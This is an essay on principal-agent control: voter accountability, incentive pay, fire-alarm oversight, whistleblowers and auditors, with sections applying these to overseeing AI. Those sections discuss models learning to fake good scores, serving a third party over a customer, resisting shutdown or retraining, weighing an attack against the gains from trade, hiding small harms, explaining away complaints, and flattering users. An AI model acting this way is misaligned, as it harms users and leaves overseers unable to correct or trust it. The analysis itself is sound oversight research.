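A clue helps only if the voter reads it correctly. In a model that Lupia developed with the political scientist Mathew McCubbins, a voter hears advice from a speaker who may be lying. Without an outside check, the advice can sway her only if she thinks the speaker probably shares her interests and may know something she doesn't. If she trusts him mistakenly, he will mislead her. A penalty for lying, or a high enough chance that someone will verify the claim, can make up for her lack of trust. Californian drivers had no reason to think that insurers shared their interests, but they could guess what the insurers wanted, so they could presumably treat the industry's support for a measure as a warning.

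In an ordinary election voters may not need even this much, because they can keep or dismiss the government according to how things have gone. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters do this badly, because they punish governments for events that no government controls. In July 1916 sharks killed four people off the New Jersey coast. Achen and Bartels compared Woodrow Wilson's results in the 1912 presidential election with those in November 1916, and estimated that the attacks reduced his vote share by about three percentage points in the state's beach counties. They also estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

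Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall challenged the shark result in 2018. Using data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, they found little systematic evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect also became smaller and statistically weaker when they made other reasonable choices in the analysis. They called the evidence inconclusive at best. Achen and Bartels defended their finding, but one state in one election was always weak evidence for it, and the larger data set should count for more. The shark data cannot confirm or refute the estimates for drought and flood, which are also harder to interpret because a government does not control rainfall but can help farmers during a drought.

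Even voters who ignored shark attacks and rainfall would often misjudge governments, because results depend partly on luck. Suppose that a good government has a good term 60% of the time and a bad government 40% of the time, and that voters re-elect after good terms and dismiss after bad ones. They will then have a 40% chance of dismissing a good government and the same chance of keeping a bad one. If half of all replacements are good, good governments will be in office 60% of the time in the long run, against 50% if voters tossed a coin. The gain is real but modest, and voters get it without knowing anything about policy. It would be smaller if they also punished governments for events outside their control, such as shark attacks.

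### What the second premise can claim

None of these studies compares a government or a large company with what people could have managed without one. The aircraft maker's shareholders almost certainly could not have built aircraft without the company. A legislature can decide not to create an agency, but voters cannot realistically run a country without delegating, so for them the comparison is mostly hypothetical. The power to correct is easier to observe. Shareholders of an ordinary public company can usually replace directors once a year, and Congress stopped the FTC's most disputed work within about two years of the hearings. Voters have to wait for an election and may then dismiss the wrong people.

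A fair version of the second premise is therefore that principals are usually better off with their agents than without them, but their control is partial, slow and uneven. It is partial because principals can change an agent's general direction but can't control much of what the agent does. It is uneven because a senator on the right subcommittee has far more control than a citizen, and a voter who knows what the insurers want has more than a neighbour who doesn't. How much the slowness matters depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. Congress could safely take two years to deal with the FTC because the companies the FTC was suing were still there afterwards.

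## Pay, penalty and dismissal tied to results

Owners who give a manager a share of the profits and voters who remove a government after a bad term are using the same method. Neither can see how hard the agent works, so they tie its pay or its job to results they can see. The principal needs very little variety to do this, since one number, such as profit, can be enough to determine a bonus or a dismissal. But the number also depends on luck and usually leaves out part of what the principal wants.

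### How large a share to pay

In the simplest case, an agent does one task, and its output is effort plus noise, meaning everything the agent does not control. The principal sees only the output and pays a fixed sum plus a share b of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use a model of this kind in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to work out how large b should be.

Suppose that an effort of e costs the agent ½ce², so that each extra unit costs more than the last. The agent works until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at an effort of b/c. A larger share therefore buys more effort. It also exposes the agent to more luck, and an agent who dislikes risk will want a higher fixed sum in return. If r measures the agent's risk aversion and s² is the variance of the noise, that exposure costs ½rb²s². The two sides together gain

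b/c − b²/(2c) − ½rb²s²

and the share that makes this gain largest is

b = 1/(1 + r c s²)

With r = 2, c = 1 and a noise of 1, the best share is 1/3. If the noise rises to 4, the best share drops to 1/9. A principal who could see effort would ask for an effort of 1, and she and the agent would together gain 1/2. When she sees only output, they gain 1/6 if the noise is 1 and 1/18 if it is 4, so a noisy enough measure destroys most of the value of hiring the agent.

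An agent who does not mind risk (r = 0) should keep the whole output, however noisy it is, and pay the principal a fixed fee, as a tenant farmer pays rent. The aircraft maker's shareholders cannot use this solution because no manager could afford the fee in a bad year.

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1987 that a fixed sum plus a share of the results is the best contract if the agent works continuously and can watch the results build up. A bonus for reaching a target, by contrast, gives an agent who has already reached it no reason to carry on.

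### Which results to count

Noise weakens the incentive, so a principal gains from any measure that removes some of it. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when a second measure is worth having. Suppose pay depends on output x, and the principal could also use a signal y. According to teaching slides from Duke University (2025), y adds nothing only if x is a sufficient statistic for both, meaning that someone who already knows x would learn nothing more about the agent's effort from y. Otherwise, the contract should use y too. Economists call this the informativeness principle. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a standard textbook counts it among the few general results in the field.

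Suppose an oil company's profit has a noise of 4, and 3 of that comes from the price of oil. The board can work out the effect of the price from other oil companies' profits and subtract it. That leaves a noise of 1, so the board can raise the chief executive's share of the profit from 1/9 to 1/3 without learning anything about drilling.

VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that companies often fail to index chief executives' bonuses to the results of their industry, although nearly every oil company does well when the oil price rises, whoever runs it. It cites the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who in 2001 blamed poor governance in companies whose shares are spread among many owners. The theory assumes that the principal writes the contract. When no shareholder owns enough to take charge, managers may have a good deal of say over their own bonuses, and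 they have no reason to ask for a measure that excludes their good luck.

### Strong rewards for what is easy to measure

A less noisy measure solves the problem only if it covers the whole job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills fairly well, but they miss curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to explain an idea aloud. If developing these qualities takes time away from teaching the tested skills, a bonus for test scores encourages teachers to neglect them. Teachers may also raise the scores without teaching anything. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test.

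Holmstrom and Milgrom studied jobs with an essential part that nobody can measure. They found that if the agent can move attention freely between tasks, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the agent does not mind risk. Suppose a builder is content to work eight hours a day on a house and will divide them between speed and care as the owner asks. The value of his work is the hours he spends on speed multiplied by the hours he spends on care. On a fixed wage, he spends four hours on each, and the value is 16. If the owner offers a bonus for finishing early, the builder works ten hours, all on speed, and the value is 10 × 0 = 0.

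Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof depends on the builder doing a fair amount of work without a bonus. They assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit and needs incentives only beyond it. They use the result to explain why contracts for commercial buildings often reward punctuality but contracts for home improvements seldom do, even though delays are common and unpleasant. A commercial buyer can specify and check the quality of the work, so the builder cannot save time by skimping on it.

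A reward for one task can also help another. If drilling pupils in grammar makes it easier to teach them to write, a bonus for teaching grammar may improve both. When tasks do compete, the principal can give the measurable ones to one person and the rest to another, or can forbid distractions instead of rewarding effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the second option to explain why a salesman whose commission already gives him a reason to return to work can run personal errands in working hours, while an official on a fixed salary faces strict rules.

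Fast food offers some evidence for the theory. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. A franchisee who lets the kitchen decay reduces the value of his own business, so the chain can safely give him a strong incentive to sell. A salaried manager would not bear that loss, so the same incentive could lead him to neglect the kitchen. The pattern fits the theory well, though it does not show how much the chains gained from either arrangement.

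The economist Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44% when Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, changed from hourly wages to pay per windscreen in the mid-1990s. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest from the company attracting faster workers. The job suits this kind of pay unusually well, because windscreens are easy to count and bad fitting is soon noticed.

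The American bank Wells Fargo tied pay to a number that was easy to count, the accounts and cards its branch staff sold. It set demanding sales targets, with bonuses for staff who met them and the risk of dismissal for those who fell short. Many employees met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million. One of them, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said that customers may not have authorized about 1.5 million deposit accounts. By then the bank had dismissed some 5,300 people for such practices over about five years, but had kept the targets.

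Multitasking explains part of what happened, because the bank counted new accounts but not whether customers wanted them. But employees also faked the results that were measured, as the teacher in Greenville did. A principal who knows only the number will mistake such fraud for success and, if the contract says so, pay for it. She needs another source of information to detect it. At Wells Fargo, a customer who found an unfamiliar account on a bank statement knew more about the fraud than the shareholders did.

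### Dismissal as a penalty

Voters cannot pay a president a commission, but they can refuse to re-elect him. The election model in the previous section treated this as a way of telling good governments from bad ones. Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) assumes that all politicians are equally able and equally selfish, so elections cannot serve that purpose. Voters in this model gain only from the threat of replacement, which makes the incumbent work, and not from the replacement itself.

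The incumbent learns how favourable conditions are, then decides how hard to work. Voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by conditions, and re-elect him if it reaches a threshold. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and staying in office is worth up to 100 units of effort to him. If voters set the threshold at 50, he meets it when conditions are above 0.5, which is half the time. The other half, he does nothing because meeting it would take more effort than the office is worth to him. The average result is 25.

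With a threshold of 90, the politician tries only in the best tenth of conditions, and the average falls to 9. A threshold of 10 also gives an average of 9, because he meets it nine times in ten but never does more than it requires. So a demanding voter can get as little as an undemanding one. If the office were worth twice as much to him, voters could set the threshold at 100 and get an average of 50. Ferejohn concluded that voters have more control when politicians value office more, and less when a defeated party can expect to return to office soon.

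He also thought that voters should keep the same threshold in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment on *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found an error in that part of his mathematics. The threshold in a later term also affects earlier terms, because an incumbent who expects a more lenient threshold later has more to lose by being voted out now. The best plan for voters is therefore to start strict and become more lenient, even though this looks like fatigue. In the case that Gieczewski and Li solved in full, where a defeated politician never returns, the chance of re-election starts at 50%, rises to about 62% in the next term and approaches 68%.

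The threat of dismissal has little effect on someone who is leaving anyway. An official in a known last term doesn't have to worry about re-election. If voters therefore refuse to grant a last term, the term before it becomes the last and the same problem arises. Ferejohn avoids this problem by assuming that parties last forever. He also mentions a remedy from the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, a pension that the official forfeits for misconduct.

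A divided electorate faces a worse problem. Suppose five voters each re-elect the incumbent only if he delivers enough to them personally. He needs three votes, so he serves the three who ask for the least and ignores the other two. Those two can gain by lowering their demands enough to join the winning group, but this pushes out others, who then lower theirs. This continues until all five ask for nothing and the incumbent does no work. In Ferejohn's model, the voters regain full control if they agree to judge him by a total, such as national income. Shareholders find that easy because they nearly all want a higher return. People who use the same AI for conflicting purposes might have more trouble agreeing.

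### Training an AI and paying one

The incentives described so far take the agent's wants as given. A commission gives a salesman money, which he already wants, in exchange for sales, but it does not make him enjoy selling. AI developers mostly use training to change what an AI wants, in the loose sense of what it tends to pursue. During training, a program adjusts a model's internal parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers call the score a reward, but unlike a commission, it is not something the model receives and keeps.

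Developers can try to train an AI to share its overseers' aims, but shareholders cannot do this with a chief executive. If training always worked, an AI would need no bonus, and the theory of pay would hardly matter. If training leaves the AI with aims of its own, its overseers are in the same position as any other principal, and can use pay only if the AI wants something they can give or withhold.

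The lesson about unmeasured tasks probably applies to training as well. If a developer scores only what is easy to check, training does not reward the model for doing the rest well, and the model could learn to manufacture a good score, as the staff at Wells Fargo did. The trade-off between incentives and risk does not carry over in the same way, because a developer does not have to compensate a model for an unlucky score.

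Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, argued that training could not align a model with all its users, because one model serves millions of people with different values. They suggested external incentives modelled on a salesman's bonus, but their experiment did not offer any. They told two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to buy either a Tesla or a petrol-driven Porsche for a customer who preferred an electric car, and also to be deeply committed to the profits of Shell Oil. They varied who would read the model's explanation.

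When Shell would not see the explanation, GPT-3.5 bought the Tesla nearly every time. When Shell would see it, the model bought the Porsche in roughly 60% to 80% of trials. GPT-4 bought the Porsche almost regardless of who would see the explanation. Phelps and Ranson took the GPT-3.5 result as a sign that models can respond to measures such as transparency rules. The evidence is weak even for that claim, because the same prompt supplied both the loyalty to Shell and the information about who would read the explanation, and GPT-4's choice barely changed. Both models are now long out of date.

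Users had begun offering chatbots money. The blogger minimaxir (2024) described a demonstration in which a model followed its instructions consistently once the prompt promised it a tip. The post also described the argument that followed over whether the effect could be measured. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, measured it on five models from 2024 and 2025. They used 198 difficult science questions and 100 engineering questions, asking each one 25 times with each of nine prompts. One prompt offered a thousand dollars for a correct answer, and another offered a trillion. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to human resources or shut it down.

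Meincke and colleagues found that neither tipping nor threatening AI models had a meaningful effect on accuracy overall. On single questions, accuracy rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, but nothing predicted the direction. A shutdown threat written as an email lowered some models' scores because they responded to the email instead of the question. A story about a mother with cancer and a billion-dollar fee raised one model's engineering score by nearly 10 points, which the researchers treat as a quirk of that model.

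These results are evidence against tipping as a way to get better answers, but much weaker evidence about paying an AI. Exam questions leave little room for a conflict of interest, and offering money can't make a model try harder if it has no reason to hold back. The promises were also empty, and a sensible human agent would have ignored them too. The models had no bank account, would not remember the conversation and could not complain if the trillion dollars was never paid.

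### Contract rights for AIs

A real test of payment would need an AI with lasting aims and a promise it could rely on. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should make such promises reliable by letting AIs that pursue their own goals make contracts, hold property and sue. Without such rights, people may switch off or retrain an AI whose goals they dislike, so the AI has reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have reason to act first. Both sides would prefer peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Enforceable contracts would allow a long series of small trades, and a side that attacked would lose its gains from future trades.

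Under this proposal, as with Ferejohn's threshold, good behaviour depends on having something to lose. Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to an AI that discounts the future at 5% a year, so that all future trade is worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200. Seizing what it wants by force would be worth 1,000, but has only a 10% chance of success and ends all trade if it fails. An attack is then worth 100 on average, and the AI does better to trade. If it becomes capable enough to succeed 30% of the time, an attack is worth 300 and the contract no longer restrains it. Such rights would therefore offer the least protection against the most capable AI, unless the gains from trade grew as fast as its chance of a successful attack.

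The gains from trade might not grow that fast. Even a very capable AI could gain something by buying from people what they produce at the lowest relative cost, but nothing guarantees that this would be worth more to it than the land and energy people use. Property could also make an attack more likely to succeed, because an AI that earns money can buy computers and hire help. The scheme also assumes that courts could enforce a contract against the AI. Armstrong questions this assumption, and Kolt's doubts about conventional remedies are also relevant to it.

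Contract rights are also hard to reconcile with training. An AI has little reason to save for a purpose that its developer may remove next month, so a credible promise of payment might require the developer to limit retraining. The developer would then be giving up some of its power to retrain the agent, which no shareholder has ever had, in order to use pay, which has had mixed results for shareholders. Enforceable rights would also make the AI more like a supplier, which can refuse a customer's instructions and keep what it has earned, whereas the precedent argument depends on a principal who can still correct the agent.

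## Inspections, and alarms raised by outsiders

A principal can learn what customers like those at Wells Fargo know by sending inspectors, or by making sure the customers can complain to someone who will act. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls the first method police patrols and the second fire alarms.

On a patrol, Congress chooses a sample of an agency's work and examines it, for example by reading documents or holding hearings. It installs an alarm by making rules that let citizens and pressure groups find out what the agency is doing and take objections to the agency, a court or Congress itself. Journalists can raise an alarm too.

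If an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and 50 are seriously wrong, a committee that examines 100 of them at random will find, on average, one bad decision every two years. If a fifth of the people wronged complain, along with 1% of those treated properly, the committee will receive about 110 complaints, of which ten are justified. Examining those complaints takes roughly the same work and finds twenty times as many bad decisions, though it still misses forty a year.

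The committee needs little knowledge for this, because the complainants have already picked out the cases and can say what went wrong. A complaint may also help legislators work out what they want. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, laws often state their goals so vaguely that Congress has trouble recognizing a violation until somebody objects.

Alarms also explain how Congress knows when to punish an agency, which Weingast and Moran's account of the FTC leaves out. Congress also patrols. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point out that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, often in response to groups that dislike a decision.

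Scholars disagree about how far such oversight keeps officials in check. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expects officials to use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating amounts to abdicating, and another that assumes oversight is enough to prevent this. Much depends on who raises the alarm. A company that loses money from a safety rule will complain whether or not the rule is good, so Congress has to discount the complaint, much as Californian drivers could discount the insurers' advice. People who each lose a little from a bad rule may never complain.

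### Notice, comment and court review

People can object to a government agency's decision only if they hear about it, and their objections have little force unless the agency must answer them. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 addresses both problems. Before making most kinds of rules, an agency must publish a proposal (notice) and accept written responses from anyone (comment). People harmed by the final rule can ask a court to strike it down, for example because the agency ignored important evidence.

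Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that politicians use such procedures to control agencies. They applied this hypothesis to "much of administrative law", as quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*. Notice stops an agency from surprising Congress with a finished policy, which is harder to undo once businesses have adapted to it. Legislators learn from comments who objects and why. Court review lets an injured party enforce the law at its own expense, and a judge does the reading that a legislator would otherwise have to do. This works even if no member of Congress understands the chemistry of a pesticide. But the procedures favour people who can afford lawyers, and tend to protect existing policy because every extra step gives opponents another chance to block a change.

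Some procedures may even weaken elected politicians. Neal Woods surveyed administrators in American states and found that they thought elected officials had less influence over the content of rules where states required regulatory analysis, especially cost-benefit tests. The survey records only impressions, and the reasons states adopt these requirements may also affect who has influence. But the result is plausible, since requiring technical analysis may favour those who can do it. Outsiders can use notice and comment more easily, because they only need to explain how a rule would hurt them.

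### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared inspection with public participation in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money, typically about $8,800 each. Villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned before building began that government auditors would certainly visit, rather than with the usual chance of about 4%. Separately, in randomly chosen villages, Olken's team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the builders accounted for the money. Some villages also received anonymous comment forms.

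Engineers later dug samples from the roads, priced the materials and asked villagers about wages. Olken compared their estimates with what each village claimed to have spent and found that, on average, about 24% of the money was missing.

The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in the audited villages. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited. Most were faulty procedures, such as missing receipts, which look suspicious but don't prove theft. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Since the auditors read their findings aloud at an open meeting, the inspections may have worked partly by informing voters. Some officials also seem to have switched to hiring relatives, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the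 project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

Participation had a much smaller effect on average. Invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but neither the invitations nor the comment forms reduced the total missing by more than about three percentage points, a change Olken could not distinguish from chance. The invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points, but theft of materials continued as before. Olken's explanation is that a labourer who exposes a stolen wage may get it back, whereas one who exposes stolen gravel shares the benefit with the whole village. Villagers' ignorance of the theft of materials doesn't seem to explain the difference, because their suspicions matched inflated prices for materials better than missing wages.

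Comment forms reduced the missing share by roughly five to nine points when schools distributed them, though the result was not statistically clear in every version of the analysis. They had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads distributed them, apparently because the heads favoured people who already liked the project. Feedback to a principal is likely to be skewed in the agent's favour if the agent chooses who may complain.

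Participation may look weak partly because Olken's average includes villages that were also expecting auditors. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) built on his experiment and found that participation substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but had no effect where there was an audit. If people stop watching once they know an inspector is coming, a principal who combines inspections with outside alarms gets less than the sum of their separate effects.

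### Who exposes corporate fraud

Shareholders have professional inspectors, but these expose only a minority of the frauds that come to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, and journalists and industry-specific regulators revealed 13% each. Auditors revealed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, revealed 7%. Shareholders themselves revealed 3%.

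These shares cover only the frauds that somebody exposed, and nobody knows who would have been best placed to expose the rest. The companies settled before any verdict, so some cases may have been gross negligence rather than fraud. The figure for employees could also be too low, because a journalist who seemed to break a story may have had a secret tip from an employee.

Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while an outsider has to go looking for it. But employees have a lot to lose by reporting it. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the employee whistleblowers who gave their names said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous.

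Money seems to encourage people to report fraud. Someone who reports fraud against the American government can claim between 15% and 30% of what it recovers. These rewards are more widely available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and employees there exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no detectable effect from the whistleblower protections that Congress introduced in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Rewards are apparently more persuasive than protection from punishment, though health care may differ from other industries in ways that their controls missed.

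### Two decades of complaints about Horizon

An alarm works only if the agent's actions harm someone who notices the harm, can trace it to its source and is free to speak. Others must then believe that person while the principal can still act. In the British Post Office scandal, the people harmed noticed almost immediately and complained for years.

The government-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied the system, already knew it could show false losses. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, began complaining almost at once, and members of Parliament took up their case. The Post Office kept insisting that the data was accurate. It held postmasters liable for the supposed losses, and until 2013 it prosecuted them itself in England and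 Wales. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, some of them went to prison, and some victims took their own lives.

The harm was severe, and a postmaster was unlikely to miss a large shortfall in her accounts, but tracing it to Horizon was much harder. The cause could be a software error, a miscount or a dishonest assistant, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled much of the evidence needed to determine which. She could complain, but mainly to the Post Office, which could demand the money from her or take her to court.

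Even so, the most damage came from people not believing the postmasters. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and the postmasters had little means of getting any. A single complaint sounded like a thief's excuse, but hundreds together were more convincing. In 2009 postmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and about 555 claimants eventually sued the Post Office. In 2019, twenty years after the computer system was first installed, a judge accepted their main contentions.

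By then the government could do little more than clear people's names and compensate them. It had paid more than £1.7 billion to over 14,000 people by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Lloyd reports that the campaign for justice sped up dramatically after a television drama, which suggests that even a court judgment may not draw enough attention. According to btw.media, five volumes of the Inquiry's report were still unpublished in July 2026, so its findings on who was responsible are incomplete.

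Fire alarms are supposed to bring complaints to legislators, and in this case they did, but Members of Parliament had no good way to check the complaints without relying on the organization accused. A principal who has been alerted to a problem may still need someone to investigate it. Here, an independent engineer with full access to Horizon's records might have settled the matter years earlier.

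### Raising the alarm about one AI that serves many people

Suppose one AI shops for ten million households and steers each towards goods that cost £5 a year more than they should. Together they lose £50 million, but no household has much reason to spend an evening investigating £5, even if it notices. The villagers in Olken's study likewise had little individual reason to investigate stolen gravel. A highly capable AI could avoid complaints by keeping every loss this small.

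People may also enjoy the behaviour that harms them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained publicly. The problem was easy to catch and fix because the flattery was blatant, users knew which company to blame, and OpenAI could restore the previous version. Users might not have complained about subtler flattery.

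Other harms are harder to trace. A person refused a loan may not know that an AI made the decision, let alone which one. But a developer that keeps good records can investigate a complaint more thoroughly than any legislature can investigate an official. It can give the same model the same request a thousand times and compare reports from all its users. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 looks like bad luck to each victim, but it affects a hundred people out of ten million. If nobody but the developer sees all the reports, though, the developer is judging complaints about its own system, as the Post Office did.

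California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report some of this information to the government. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. The law is aimed at catastrophic risks, so it would not require a developer to report the £5 overcharge.

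The developer's staff may notice problems that users cannot, but they have not always been free to speak. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise not to criticize the company or else risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. The Californian law forbids retaliation against employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a grave danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It offers no reward, so it may have only a modest effect if AI companies resemble those that Dyck and colleagues studied.

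Staff can report only what they see, and they may see very little of what an AI does when it works largely alone. Another AI might report the wrongdoing instead. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Opus 4, given access to email and told to act boldly, sometimes reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities or the press. These tests concerned wrongdoing by people. The results may not apply to a model reporting another copy of itself, because the copies share the same training and any bad aims it produced.

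People who raise an alarm about a highly capable AI might also meet more effective resistance than the postmasters did. Horizon displayed false figures, but people had to defend them. An AI could offer a plausible explanation for every complaint, and an overseer unable to judge the explanation might accept it, as the courts accepted Horizon's figures.

Even a complaint that everyone believes can come too late. Congress took about two years to restrain the FTC, and OpenAI took a few days to withdraw its update, but in both cases the agent's work could be stopped or reversed. If an AI could do something irreversible in an hour, a principal who waited for injured people to complain could not prevent it. Someone would have to inspect the system beforehand, and that inspector would need much of the technical knowledge that a principal doesn't need when relying on complaints.

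## Independent auditing

A principal who cannot judge technical work can hire somebody who can. Every year an audit firm checks the aircraft maker's accounts on behalf of the nurse and the other shareholders. The audit team may have a few dozen members, while the company makes millions of payments. The auditors can cope because they only have to test what the managers claim, not understand everything the company does.

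### How a few people check a large company

Auditors call these claims assertions. If the accounts show $50 million of spare engines, the managers are asserting that the engines exist, that the company owns them, that they are worth $50 million and that the list is complete. Each assertion needs its own test. An auditor who picks engines from the list and looks for them in the warehouse may find that one doesn't exist. To find an engine that is missing from the list, she has to start in the warehouse and check the engines there against the list. The direction matters even more for debts, because a company that wants to look healthy will leave debts out, and no sample of its recorded entries will contain them.

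An auditor doesn't need to check every entry in a ledger. If 1% of the entries are false and she draws 300 at random, the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She therefore has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one false entry. This is almost equally true for a ledger of 100,000 entries and one of 100 million. The number of entries she needs to check depends on how rare an error she wants to catch, and hardly at all on how varied the company's business is.

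If one entry in 100,000 is false, an auditor needs about 300,000 random draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. One huge false entry can do more damage than a thousand small ones, so auditors often sample dollars instead of entries, which makes a $1 million payment a hundred times as likely to be picked as a $10,000 one.

The arithmetic also holds only if the company cannot predict which entries she will draw. If a bookkeeper knows that she only checks payments above $10,000, he can keep the false ones below that amount, and she will find none of them in her 300 draws.

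Auditors save further work by testing the company's internal controls, its checks on its own staff. If two people must approve every large payment, the auditor can pick some payments and look for both approvals. If the rule seems to work, she examines fewer payments herself and relies on the company's employees for most of the checking. This method fails if the two approvers conspire or if a senior manager can overrule them.

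An auditor can also check with outsiders, for example by writing to the bank to confirm how much money the company has. This check is only as reliable as her control over how the reply reaches her. The Italian dairy group Parmalat defeated it with a forged letter, supposedly from Bank of America, showing almost €4 billion in an account. The bank said in December 2003 that the account did not exist.

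### Who chooses and pays the auditor

None of these methods helps if the auditor does not want to find problems. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. An auditor could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants still hired their own auditors. They paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, when an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, and some auditors evidently never took the measurements.

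The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

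Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. Back-checks of the same plants found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules at once also reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors alone cannot explain the change.

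Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants that had polluted the most. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders. Honest audits might have changed little if nobody had been willing to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for instance, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. The changes together did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

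### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was hiding debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief. Andersen knew about many of these partnerships and accepted the accounting. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

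Enron acknowledged an inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2001, corrected more than four years of accounts in November and went bankrupt in December. Andersen's staff had meanwhile destroyed large numbers of documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions to the jury were flawed, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its staff and clients.

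Another Andersen client, the telecommunications company WorldCom, admitted in June 2002 that it had misstated billions of dollars of costs. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. The Act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It made a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step down after five years. Chief executives had to certify the accounts personally. Companies also had to assess their internal controls, and auditors of the larger ones had to give their own opinion on those controls.

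The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee auditors. The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so audit firms cannot threaten its income. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the SEC urged Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

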